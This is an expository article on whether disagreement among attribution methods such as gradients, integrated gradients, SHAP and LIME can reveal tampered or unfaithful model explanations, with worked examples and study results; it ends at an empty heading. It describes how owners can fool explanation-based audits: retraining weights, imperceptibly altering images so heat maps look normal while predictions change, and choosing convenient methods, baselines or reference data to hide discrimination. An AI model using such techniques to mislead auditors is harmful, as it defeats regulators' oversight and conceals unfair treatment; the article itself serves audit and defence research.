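# Disagreement among interpretability methods as a signal of tampering or unfaithfulness

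## What the methods measure and how their answers are compared

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many of them return an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to that output. A feature may be a pixel, a word or an entry on a loan form. Attributions matter to people who did not build the model, such as regulators. A bank may give a regulator its credit-scoring model along with an explanation in which income and debt drive the decisions. A trained network is a long list of numbers, so the regulator cannot simply look up the model's true reasons and has to apply interpretability methods independently, then check the bank's explanation against the results.

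Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, treat the model's developer as the possible adversary. The developer has full access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and knows that outsiders will examine the model. This differs from the more familiar attack on machine learning, in which an outsider tries to cause someone else's model to make mistakes.

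Methods that use different mathematics often give different answers about the same output. If an owner alters a model to distort one method's answer, a second method might still give the same answer as before, and the disagreement would be a warning of tampering. But because of what the methods measure, they can also disagree when nobody has tampered with the model, or agree on a wrong answer.

### Four families of methods

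In the formulas below, f(x) is the single number being explained, such as the score for one class, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input. The baseline x′ is the reference value that represents an absent feature, such as zero, a black pixel or an average.

Gradient methods score a feature by how the output responds to tiny changes in it. The plain gradient does this at the input itself:

Gradientᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

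Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the feature travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. Unlike plain gradient scores, these scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

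Grad-CAM is a gradient method for image networks. It takes the activation maps from the last layer that still has a spatial layout, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them into a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the input, using rules that preserve the total. It is close to the gradient methods because its original rules are equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying the gradient by the input (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*).

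Perturbation methods remove or replace features and record how the output changes. Occlusion takes away one feature, or one patch of an image, at a time:

Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest sit at the baseline. The score of feature i is a weighted average of what adding i does to v, summed over every set S that lacks i:

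Shapleyᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here s is the number of features in S. If the features arrive in random order, the weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Since n features form 2ⁿ sets, exact calculation becomes impractical as n grows. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a group of approximations called SHAP. The older method LIME masks random features in many copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs with more weight on copies close to the original, and reports the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same regression returns exact Shapley values under one particular weighting with no penalty on complexity, but LIME's usual weighting is a rule of thumb that does not produce them.

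Activation patching works inside the model. It copies an internal activation from one run into another run and measures the change in output. If a(x) is the activation of some component on input x, and z is a second, contrasting input, then:

Patching effect = f(x, with a(x) replaced by a(z)) − f(x)

A large effect is evidence that the output depends on the information the component carries, but the copied activation can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

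A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The linear version computes:

p(x) = σ(w · a(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the property, but not that the model uses it, because the formula does not include f.

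### A worked example

Methods can disagree about a model that nobody has altered. An example is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. It rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then saturates, meaning that more input no longer raises it. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this shape to show how gradient and perturbation methods fail once an output has saturated.

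| Method | Calculation | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | At (1, 1) the sum is 2, past the bend, so the slope is zero in both directions | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and likewise for x₂ | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Along the line (α, α) the slope is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | A feature adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, and the two orders are equally likely | (0.5, 0.5) |

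The zeros are accurate in a narrow sense, because neither a tiny change to the input nor the removal of one feature changes the output. But it would be wrong to conclude that the inputs are irrelevant, since removing both would reduce the output to 0. The plain gradient and occlusion belong to different families and agree perfectly, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right, because both start at (1, 1) and neither moves far enough to leave the flat part of the function. Methods within the same family can also disagree, as plain and integrated gradients do here, and as occlusion and the Shapley value do. An auditor who picks one method from each family may therefore still pick two with the same blind spot.

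LIME can give either result, depending on how it weights the masked copies. If all four copies, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), have equal weight, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5. As the weighting concentrates on copies close to (1, 1), the coefficients approach 0.

The baseline matters as much as the method. With (1, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients also gives (0, 0), because the output is 1 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), and with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives (0, 1). They argue that both results are valid because each baseline defines a different comparison. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when they use the same baseline. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with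 a zero baseline, integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

A probe and an intervention can also disagree about a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). Suppose the network computes u = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = max(0, u), and outputs 1 − h. When each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), u is −1 if both are on, 0 if one is on and 1 if neither is. A linear probe on u can therefore detect perfectly whether both inputs are on. But copying u from a run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so the output does not depend on whether both inputs are on or only one is. Copying u from a run on (0, 0) instead changes the output to 0, so the result of patching depends on which run the auditor copies from.

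### Measures of disagreement

To compare methods over thousands of outputs, an auditor needs a numerical measure of how much they disagree. The difference between raw scores does not work well because a LIME coefficient, a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities on different scales. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods in their jobs, and 24 of them considered the raw values incomparable. Instead, 21 of the 25 looked at the set of top features, 19 at whether each top feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 at the order of the top features.

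Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, three of which do most of the work:

- Top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. The ranking goes by size and ignores sign.
- Sign agreement is the share of the top k that both explanations include with the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares two orderings of a chosen set of features, or of all of them. It uses Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.

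The remaining measures are stricter or finer versions, such as the share of top features that hold exactly the same position in both lists.

These measures can give different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose one method explains a loan refusal with the scores income 0.50, debt −0.30, postcode 0.20, job tenure 0.10 and age 0.05. Another gives income 0.90, postcode −0.60, debt −0.50, age 0.20 and job tenure 0.10. The top-3 overlap is 1, because both lists contain income, debt and postcode, but the top-2 overlap is 0.5. Rank correlation over all five features is high, at 0.8. Sign agreement among the top three is 0.67, because one method counts postcode towards refusal and the other counts it against. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would care most about that reversal, which neither the top-3 overlap nor the rank correlation reflects.

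Some overlap is also expected by chance. Two random rankings of n features share, on average, k/n of their top k. With seven features and k = 5, that average is 0.71, and the overlap cannot fall below 0.6 however much the methods differ. Among the thousands of words in a document, the same overlap would be far above chance. A warning threshold therefore has to depend on both k and n.

In the saturated example, the measures do rather badly because they discard the size of the scores. One pair of methods gives (0, 0), meaning that neither input matters, and the other gives (0.5, 0.5), meaning that both matter equally. The top-2 overlap is still 1, since there are only two features. Rank correlation is undefined because both explanations tie the features. Only sign agreement detects the difference, and only if the auditor counts zero as different from positive.

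Comparisons also need a common unit. On images, LIME and SHAP often score patches of neighbouring pixels while gradient methods score single pixels, so Krishna and colleagues compared methods only within each group.

### Tampering and unfaithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses to produce its output. The plain gradient in the saturated example is unfaithful as an account of which inputs the output depends on, although nobody has interfered with anything. Tampering is a deliberate change to the input, the model or the choice of explanation to make the explanation misleading. The two cases differ in somebody's intention and the model's history, which an attribution doesn't show, so an auditor may see exactly the same scores in both. Disagreement between methods can therefore show at most that some explanation needs checking. Krishna and colleagues found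 a good deal of disagreement between popular methods on ordinary models.

Tampering can occur in three places, which correspond to entries in the catalogue of attacks that Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, compiled:

- **The input.** A slight change to an image leaves the model's prediction the same and produces a very different explanation.
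- **The model's weights.** Retraining changes the explanations across a whole set of inputs while the predictions stay nearly the same. Poisoned training data can have the same effect, since it works by way of the weights that training produces.
- **The choice of explanation.** The model and the input stay as they were, and the owner presents an explanation that fits the predictions but gives misleading reasons for them.

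The last of these takes the least effort. An owner who wanted to hide the role of x₁ in min(1, x₁ + x₂) could submit the plain gradient at (1, 1), correctly computed from an unaltered model. Integrated gradients with a conveniently chosen baseline would work just as well.

For some attribution methods, an owner cannot change the attributions by altering the weights unless the model's output also changes on some input. These methods satisfy implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as the requirement that two models with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. Plain gradients satisfy it because the slope of a function does not depend on how a network computes the function. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values satisfy it because their formulas involve only f and the auditor's settings.

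Methods that pass scores backwards from layer to layer can violate it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks, where ReLU(z) means max(0, z):

Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back the difference between each unit's value and its value on a reference input. With its basic rule for nonlinear units, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B. LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks.

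Papers disagree about whether LRP is implementation invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it with DeepLIFT among the methods that lack this property, whereas Sarpong and Commey say it has the property under standard rules on particular types of network. One pair of networks that compute the same function but get different scores is enough to refute the general claim, so an auditor who relies on LRP has to check the architecture first. The requirement makes little sense for probes and activation patching, because they examine the internal workings that an implementation-invariant method must ignore.

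With an invariant method, an owner can change the attributions only by changing the model's output on some input. This gives limited protection, because the change can be tiny or affect only inputs that no user ever submits. The altered model can therefore agree with the original on every test case and still have different attributions.

### The hypothesis

The cases in the following sections test the hypothesis that a manipulation aimed at one family of methods leaves traces in the results of another, so that comparing families can expose it. Wang and colleagues altered text classifiers so that their gradients were misleading. They reasoned that LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients, would be unaffected, and advised auditors to use "multiple analysis techniques, as varied as possible". Baniecki and Biecek also list combining several explanation methods as a defence, because an attacker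 who has targeted one method has not necessarily changed the results of the others.

The formulas partly support this. Suppose an altered model's output stays within a small ε of the original's on every input, including masked ones. Occlusion and Shapley scores are built from differences between outputs, so no score can move by more than 2ε. The plain gradient has no such limit, because a very small change in output can still have a steep slope. For integrated gradients, the sum of the scores can move by at most 2ε, but the individual scores have no such limit.

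Now suppose that the alteration affects only unrealistic inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model receives in use. A loan application with half its entries replaced by averages may be one. Perturbation methods query the model on such inputs, so their scores can change a lot. The plain gradient at a realistic input does not change, provided that the function is unchanged immediately around that input.

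Each of these alterations would mislead one family of methods but have little effect on another. However, this argument doesn't cover a model that combines them. Wang and colleagues expected that some technique specific to each method could mislead it, but left open whether a single model could mislead them all. Whether comparing methods would expose such a model depends on transfer, the extent to which a manipulation aimed at one method also changes the answer of another. If the second method's answer doesn't change, the two will disagree, which warns the auditor. If the manipulation transfers fully, both methods give the same false answer and comparing them reveals no problem.

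Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods carries information about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of what an absent feature means. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. This is a serious objection to comparing methods from different families, which differ in these respects by design. The saturated example supports it, since the methods disagreed completely about an honest model.

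The objection is weaker if an auditor fixes the settings, measures how much the same two methods disagree on similar models known to be unaltered, and treats only a larger disagreement as a warning. The differences between the methods then affect both measurements. However, such reference models are not always available, and even with them some unaltered models will exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. The more the methods disagree in ordinary use, the higher the threshold has to be.

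## How far methods disagree on models nobody has altered

Disagreement between methods is a useful warning only if unaltered models seldom produce it, but they often do. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

### Measured levels of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues measured how much two perturbation methods and four gradient methods disagreed. The perturbation methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The team raised the number of samples until the scores stopped changing, so sampling error explains little of the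 disagreement they found.

Two of their datasets, COMPAS and German Credit, were tables. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age, race and number of prior offences, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty features. On each they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. The gradient methods do not work on the random forest or the boosted trees. For text they trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to sort sentences from news articles into four topics. For images they used ResNet-18, a ready-made network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, on 1,449 photographs.

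On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. A check that flagged any negative correlation would therefore flag an unaltered model. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features and so more possible orderings. It was also at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression.

For text, the comparison used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of these words, compared with 25% expected by chance. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was around 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was around 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same position in both lists, though two random orderings of 44 words would match in only about 2% of positions.

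On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each photograph, agreed closely, with a top-feature overlap of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what two random orderings would give. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the difference. But the two comparisons also involved different methods, so the effect of unit size can't be separated from the effect of method.

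The team then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. For each pair of methods, the team picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to say which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

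Relying on intuition is the most worrying of these for an audit, because an owner who wants to hide a model's use of race will supply an explanation that looks sensible, and a reader who settles conflicts by intuition will prefer it to the accurate one. Participants were no more systematic at work. Of the 14 who said they encountered disagreements there, 7 used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way of resolving them, and only 2 tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

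### Why honest methods differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a mathematical account of where the disagreement comes from. They prove that eight common methods all do the same thing: they replace the model f with a simple linear function g that imitates it around the input x₀. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of nearby inputs on which g has to imitate f, and in how they measure the error:

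g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change to the input, drawn from the distribution Z, and ℓ is the error. Gradient methods fit the slope of g to the slope of f, while most perturbation methods fit the output of g to the output of f. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme.

The account predicts disagreement even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose a lender scores the risk of an applicant as f = 2 × debt + 0.5 × postcode score, and an applicant has a debt of 1 and a postcode score of 10. With a baseline of zero, the methods give:

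| Method | Inputs on which g has to imitate f | Scores for debt and postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Points immediately around the input | (2, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | Points scattered around the input by random noise | (2, 0.5) |
| Gradient × input | The end of the line from zero to the input | (2, 5) |
| Integrated gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | (2, 5) |
| Occlusion | Masked inputs that differ in a single feature | (2, 5) |
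| LIME | Masked inputs, with more weight on those close to the original | (2, 5) |
| KernelSHAP | Masked inputs, with Shapley weights | (2, 5) |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while the other methods return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature. Debt ranks first in one group of methods and postcode in the other. Lenders also often rescale features to average zero, so about half of the values are negative if they are spread evenly. The two groups then give opposite signs to about half of the features, even though the model is linear and nobody has altered it.

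Krishna and colleagues found that on tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues found the same grouping in a neural network that predicts life expectancy, where LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion also agreed with integrated gradients. On tables, then, the main split is within the gradient methods rather than between gradient and perturbation methods. An auditor should expect fairly similar scores from integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, but not from the plain gradient and either of them. On text, however, the gradient methods correlated better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP, so the expected level of agreement has to come from measurements on the same kind of data.

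Curvature in the model's function f is another source of disagreement. Han and colleagues prove that if a linear explanation fits f well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between f and the best linear function. No explanation can therefore be best everywhere unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, the constant function 1 matches the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂) exactly around (1, 1) but is wrong by 1 at (0, 0).

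Researchers interpret this disagreement differently. Krishna and colleagues suggest that as models grow more complex, the methods may produce "differently false explanations". Han and colleagues argue that two conflicting explanations can each be accurate within their own neighbourhood. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP should differ even when both are faithful. The linear lender example supports this view, because both sets of scores are correct but measure different things. One measures the effect of a small change in debt, and the other measures how much this applicant's debt adds compared with no debt. Disagreement is therefore not a sign of unfaithfulness until the auditor has ruled out that the methods are measuring different things.

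*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an auditor learns nothing about a model from a single explanation of one decision, unless the auditor also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. One gradient reveals every weight of a model known to be linear, but if the model is an unknown network, the same gradient is compatible with almost any behaviour a short distance away. This is a reason not to rely on one explanation. It also gives some support for collecting several, since each explanation that covers a different neighbourhood rules out some possibilities.

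### What a warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how common tampering is as well as on how often honest models set it off. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that owners have tampered with 1 model in 100, and that a check for disagreement flags 90% of tampered models and 20% of untampered ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are tampered and 9,900 are not, so the check flags 90 of the former and 1,980 of the latter:

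Share of flagged models that are tampered = 90 / (90 + 1,980) ≈ 4%

An auditor would have to investigate 23 flagged models, on average, to find a tampered one. A flag still raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 4%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. But for half of the flagged models to be tampered, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.9%. Flags are more reliable where tampering is more common. If owners had tampered with 1 model in 10, a third of the flagged models would be tampered.

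An auditor could add a second check with another pair of methods and pursue only the models that both checks flagged. If the two checks made independent errors, 81 tampered and 396 untampered models would remain, and the tampered share would rise to 17%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the first check flags untampered models for reasons such as saturation or unscaled features, and those will often trigger the second check too.

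A trusted version of the same model would help more. Suppose a regulator approved a model last year and kept a copy, and the lender now submits an update. The auditor can run the same pair of methods on both versions and look only at how much the disagreement has changed. For the lender's linear model, the plain gradient and integrated gradients conflict just as much after an honest update as before it if the weights stay roughly the same, so the update raises no alarm. If this comparison cut false alarms from 20% to 1% and still caught 90% of tampered models, 90 of 189 flagged models (48%) would be tampered.

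An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model may not need a second method, because running one method on both versions would show whether its answers had changed. But honest updates change explanations too. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. Retraining one network would probably change explanations less, since these are two very different kinds of model. Still, the auditor would need several honest retrainings to know how much change is normal. A lender submitting its first model has no trusted version to offer, and if the earlier version was dishonest from the start, later tampering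 would look normal.

### What could settle a disagreement

An auditor could try to measure which of two conflicting explanations is more faithful. Researchers have proposed many metrics for this, most of which change some features and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Comprehensiveness removes the features the explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency keeps only those features and records the same fall, so a smaller one is better. Infidelity measures the gap between the change the attribution predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better.

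These metrics can contradict each other as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then evaluate three explanations of that score:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
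|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 have little effect without the others and produce a score of only 1 by themselves, so sufficiency ranks that explanation last.

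This also happens outside invented examples. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that metrics disagree on tabular classification. For language models, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two metrics to the explanations that four older models wrote for their own answers to commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 36% to 54% across models. Two coin tosses would differ half of the time, but the rate of disagreement expected by chance depends on how often each metric passes an explanation. Because these were written justifications, the figure doesn't directly measure disagreement among attribution methods.

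The choice of metric can also determine in advance which method scores best. When Han and colleagues tested explanations by setting features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the kind of change its own formula uses. An auditor who zeroes features to settle a dispute between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP has therefore largely decided it in KernelSHAP's favor.

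One response is to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows the true explanation of a real model, so the test uses random explanations as the unfaithful ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored best. This is a reason to prefer them for rejecting nonsense explanations, but it is weak evidence about tampering, because a misleading explanation designed to look plausible is much harder to tell from an honest one than random scores are.

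Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement cannot remove the conflict, because a general requirement that explanations be faithful does not specify what they should describe about the model. They argue that only an explanation's purpose can determine that. Their test case is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Since the applicant wants to know why they were refused instead of approved, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualified.

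An explanation's purpose does not always determine which method to use. In another of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Occlusion, which replaces one factor at a time, gives 4 to each of the interacting factors, so the notice would list credit history and credit use instead. The two perturbation methods, both computed correctly, share neither of their top two reasons. Shapley values avoid counting the joint effect twice, but the resulting notice would give the applicant no reason to check the lender's figure for credit use for mistakes. US rules do not prescribe a method, so the lender can choose.

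### Picking the convenient explanation

That freedom makes it possible to mislead people without altering a model. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own software, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. A range of explanations is useful to the team, but the bank can choose the method, its settings, the model from among several that are equally accurate, and the reference data that represent a typical person. In a small example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to another by comparing a person with everyone instead of with that person's own group.

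The range is wider still for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for every person in the German Credit data. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank account entry, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex and age. A provider can also rerun a randomized method such as LIME until it gives a suitable answer. Some software lets the provider choose which features may appear in explanations, and leaving out the protected ones ensures that no explanation points to discrimination.

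Hiding discrimination is the best-studied motive, but Goethals and colleagues add others. A manufacturer might blame an accident on the driver, or a lender might give unwanted applicants advice they cannot follow. Either explanation can be technically correct.

The checks described so far are badly suited to catching this. The model is identical to any trusted copy, so comparing the two will show no difference. The provider's explanation also falls within the ordinary range of honest answers, so its disagreement with the auditor's results will look normal.

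Requiring several methods could narrow the provider's freedom, but only if the regulator names them. If the lender with the linear model wanted to play down its use of postcodes, it could submit the plain gradient, which ranks debt first. If it also had to submit integrated gradients, the regulator would see that postcode contributed more than debt to this applicant's score. A lender free to choose its methods could instead submit the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank debt first. The regulator would also have to fix the settings, the baseline and the reference data, and require lenders to report every run of a randomised method. Goethals and colleagues recommend a similar approach, starting with disclosure of methods and settings and later adding agreed standards and independent auditors. They accept that disclosure alone would leave some room for manipulation.

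Even under a complete rule, the provider can train several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations look best. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independent data. This is good advice when the examiner knows what to look for, but a direct test of discrimination by sex will not reveal that the model relies on postcodes, which an attribution might. Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge that direct tests can resemble explanation methods, and say what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them. Their objection is therefore much weaker against a comparison of methods that the examiner chooses and runs.

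## Whether a second method notices an altered image

An adversary can leave the model untouched and change a single image too slightly for anyone to see. The adversary may want the model to give a wrong answer while its explanation still looks normal, so that a reader trusts the answer, or may want to keep the answer but replace the explanation, to hide what the model used. If the adversary designed the change to fool only one attribution method, a second method may give a conflicting result and expose it.

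### Transfer between four methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, studied the case in which the answer changes and the explanation does not. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that a network had classified correctly. They altered each one so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, while one attribution method still produced nearly the same heat map as before. They repeated this for four methods:

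- The plain gradient.
- CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer using the weights of the network's final layer.
- MASK, a perturbation method that searches for a small region whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score.
- RTS, a separate network trained to predict the important region in a single pass.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 98% to 100% of the attempts produced the chosen wrong class. For every method, the heat maps of the altered images shared more than half of their highlighted area with those of the original images. Results were similar for a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. A doctor would see a wrong diagnosis next to a map that looked just like the one for the correct diagnosis.

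The team then took the images altered to target each method and ran the other three methods on them. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the heat maps of the altered and original images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is for ordinary adversarial images, which change the prediction without any attempt to control the explanation.

| Method that explains the image | Aimed at plain gradient | Aimed at CAM | Aimed at MASK | Aimed at RTS | Aimed at no method |
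|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | **0.04** | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | **0.05** | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | **0.09** | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | **0.01** | 0.22 |

The targeted method's map, in bold, barely changes. The other methods' maps usually change about as much as they do for an ordinary adversarial image, and images aimed at MASK change the RTS map more than three times as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer poorly between methods.

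An attack on one method can still partly transfer to another. The distance for an ordinary adversarial image shows how far a method's map moves when the adversary doesn't try to prevent it, and the bold figure shows how far it moves when the adversary targets that method. Images aimed at CAM reduce the MASK distance from 0.28 to 0.18, and a direct attack on MASK reduces it to 0.09. The images aimed at CAM therefore achieve about half the reduction of a direct attack, and a similar calculation gives 43% for RTS. Images aimed at the plain gradient have no such effect on CAM or RTS, so how much a second method helps depends on the pair.

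The comparison in the table also requires the original image, which an auditor rarely has. Without it, the auditor can only compare two methods' maps of the altered image with each other. The distances in the table do not show how much those maps differ, or whether they differ more than they would for a clean image.

Zhang and colleagues explain the low transfer by arguing that each method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour. The plain gradient uses only the slope of the output. MASK relates inputs to outputs without using the activations in between. CAM uses those activations but does not measure how the output responds to changes in the input. RTS relies on a separate network, which may behave differently from the model being explained. An adversary who targets one method therefore has to make the altered image look normal in only one respect, and can do so in many ways.

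To test how freely an adversary could control the maps, the team tried to make them highlight a random patch unrelated to the original image or the wrong class. At least 99% of these images still produced the chosen wrong class. The CAM maps were a distance of 0.04 from the false patch and 0.50 from the original map. For the plain gradient, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so its maps were much harder to control. The team suggests this is because the adversary has to exploit the gradient to change the prediction, which makes it difficult to leave the gradient as it was.

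Integrated gradients ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. If the original image is the baseline, the altered image's scores add up to the change in output. For example, if the alteration raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.05 to 0.95, the scores sum to 0.90. Their absolute values must then sum to at least 0.90, so the adversary cannot make them all zero. But if that total is spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, each pixel's score is only about 0.00002. Zhang and colleagues, who prove the general bound, acknowledge that it does not rule out an effective attack.

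### Two difficulties with using several methods

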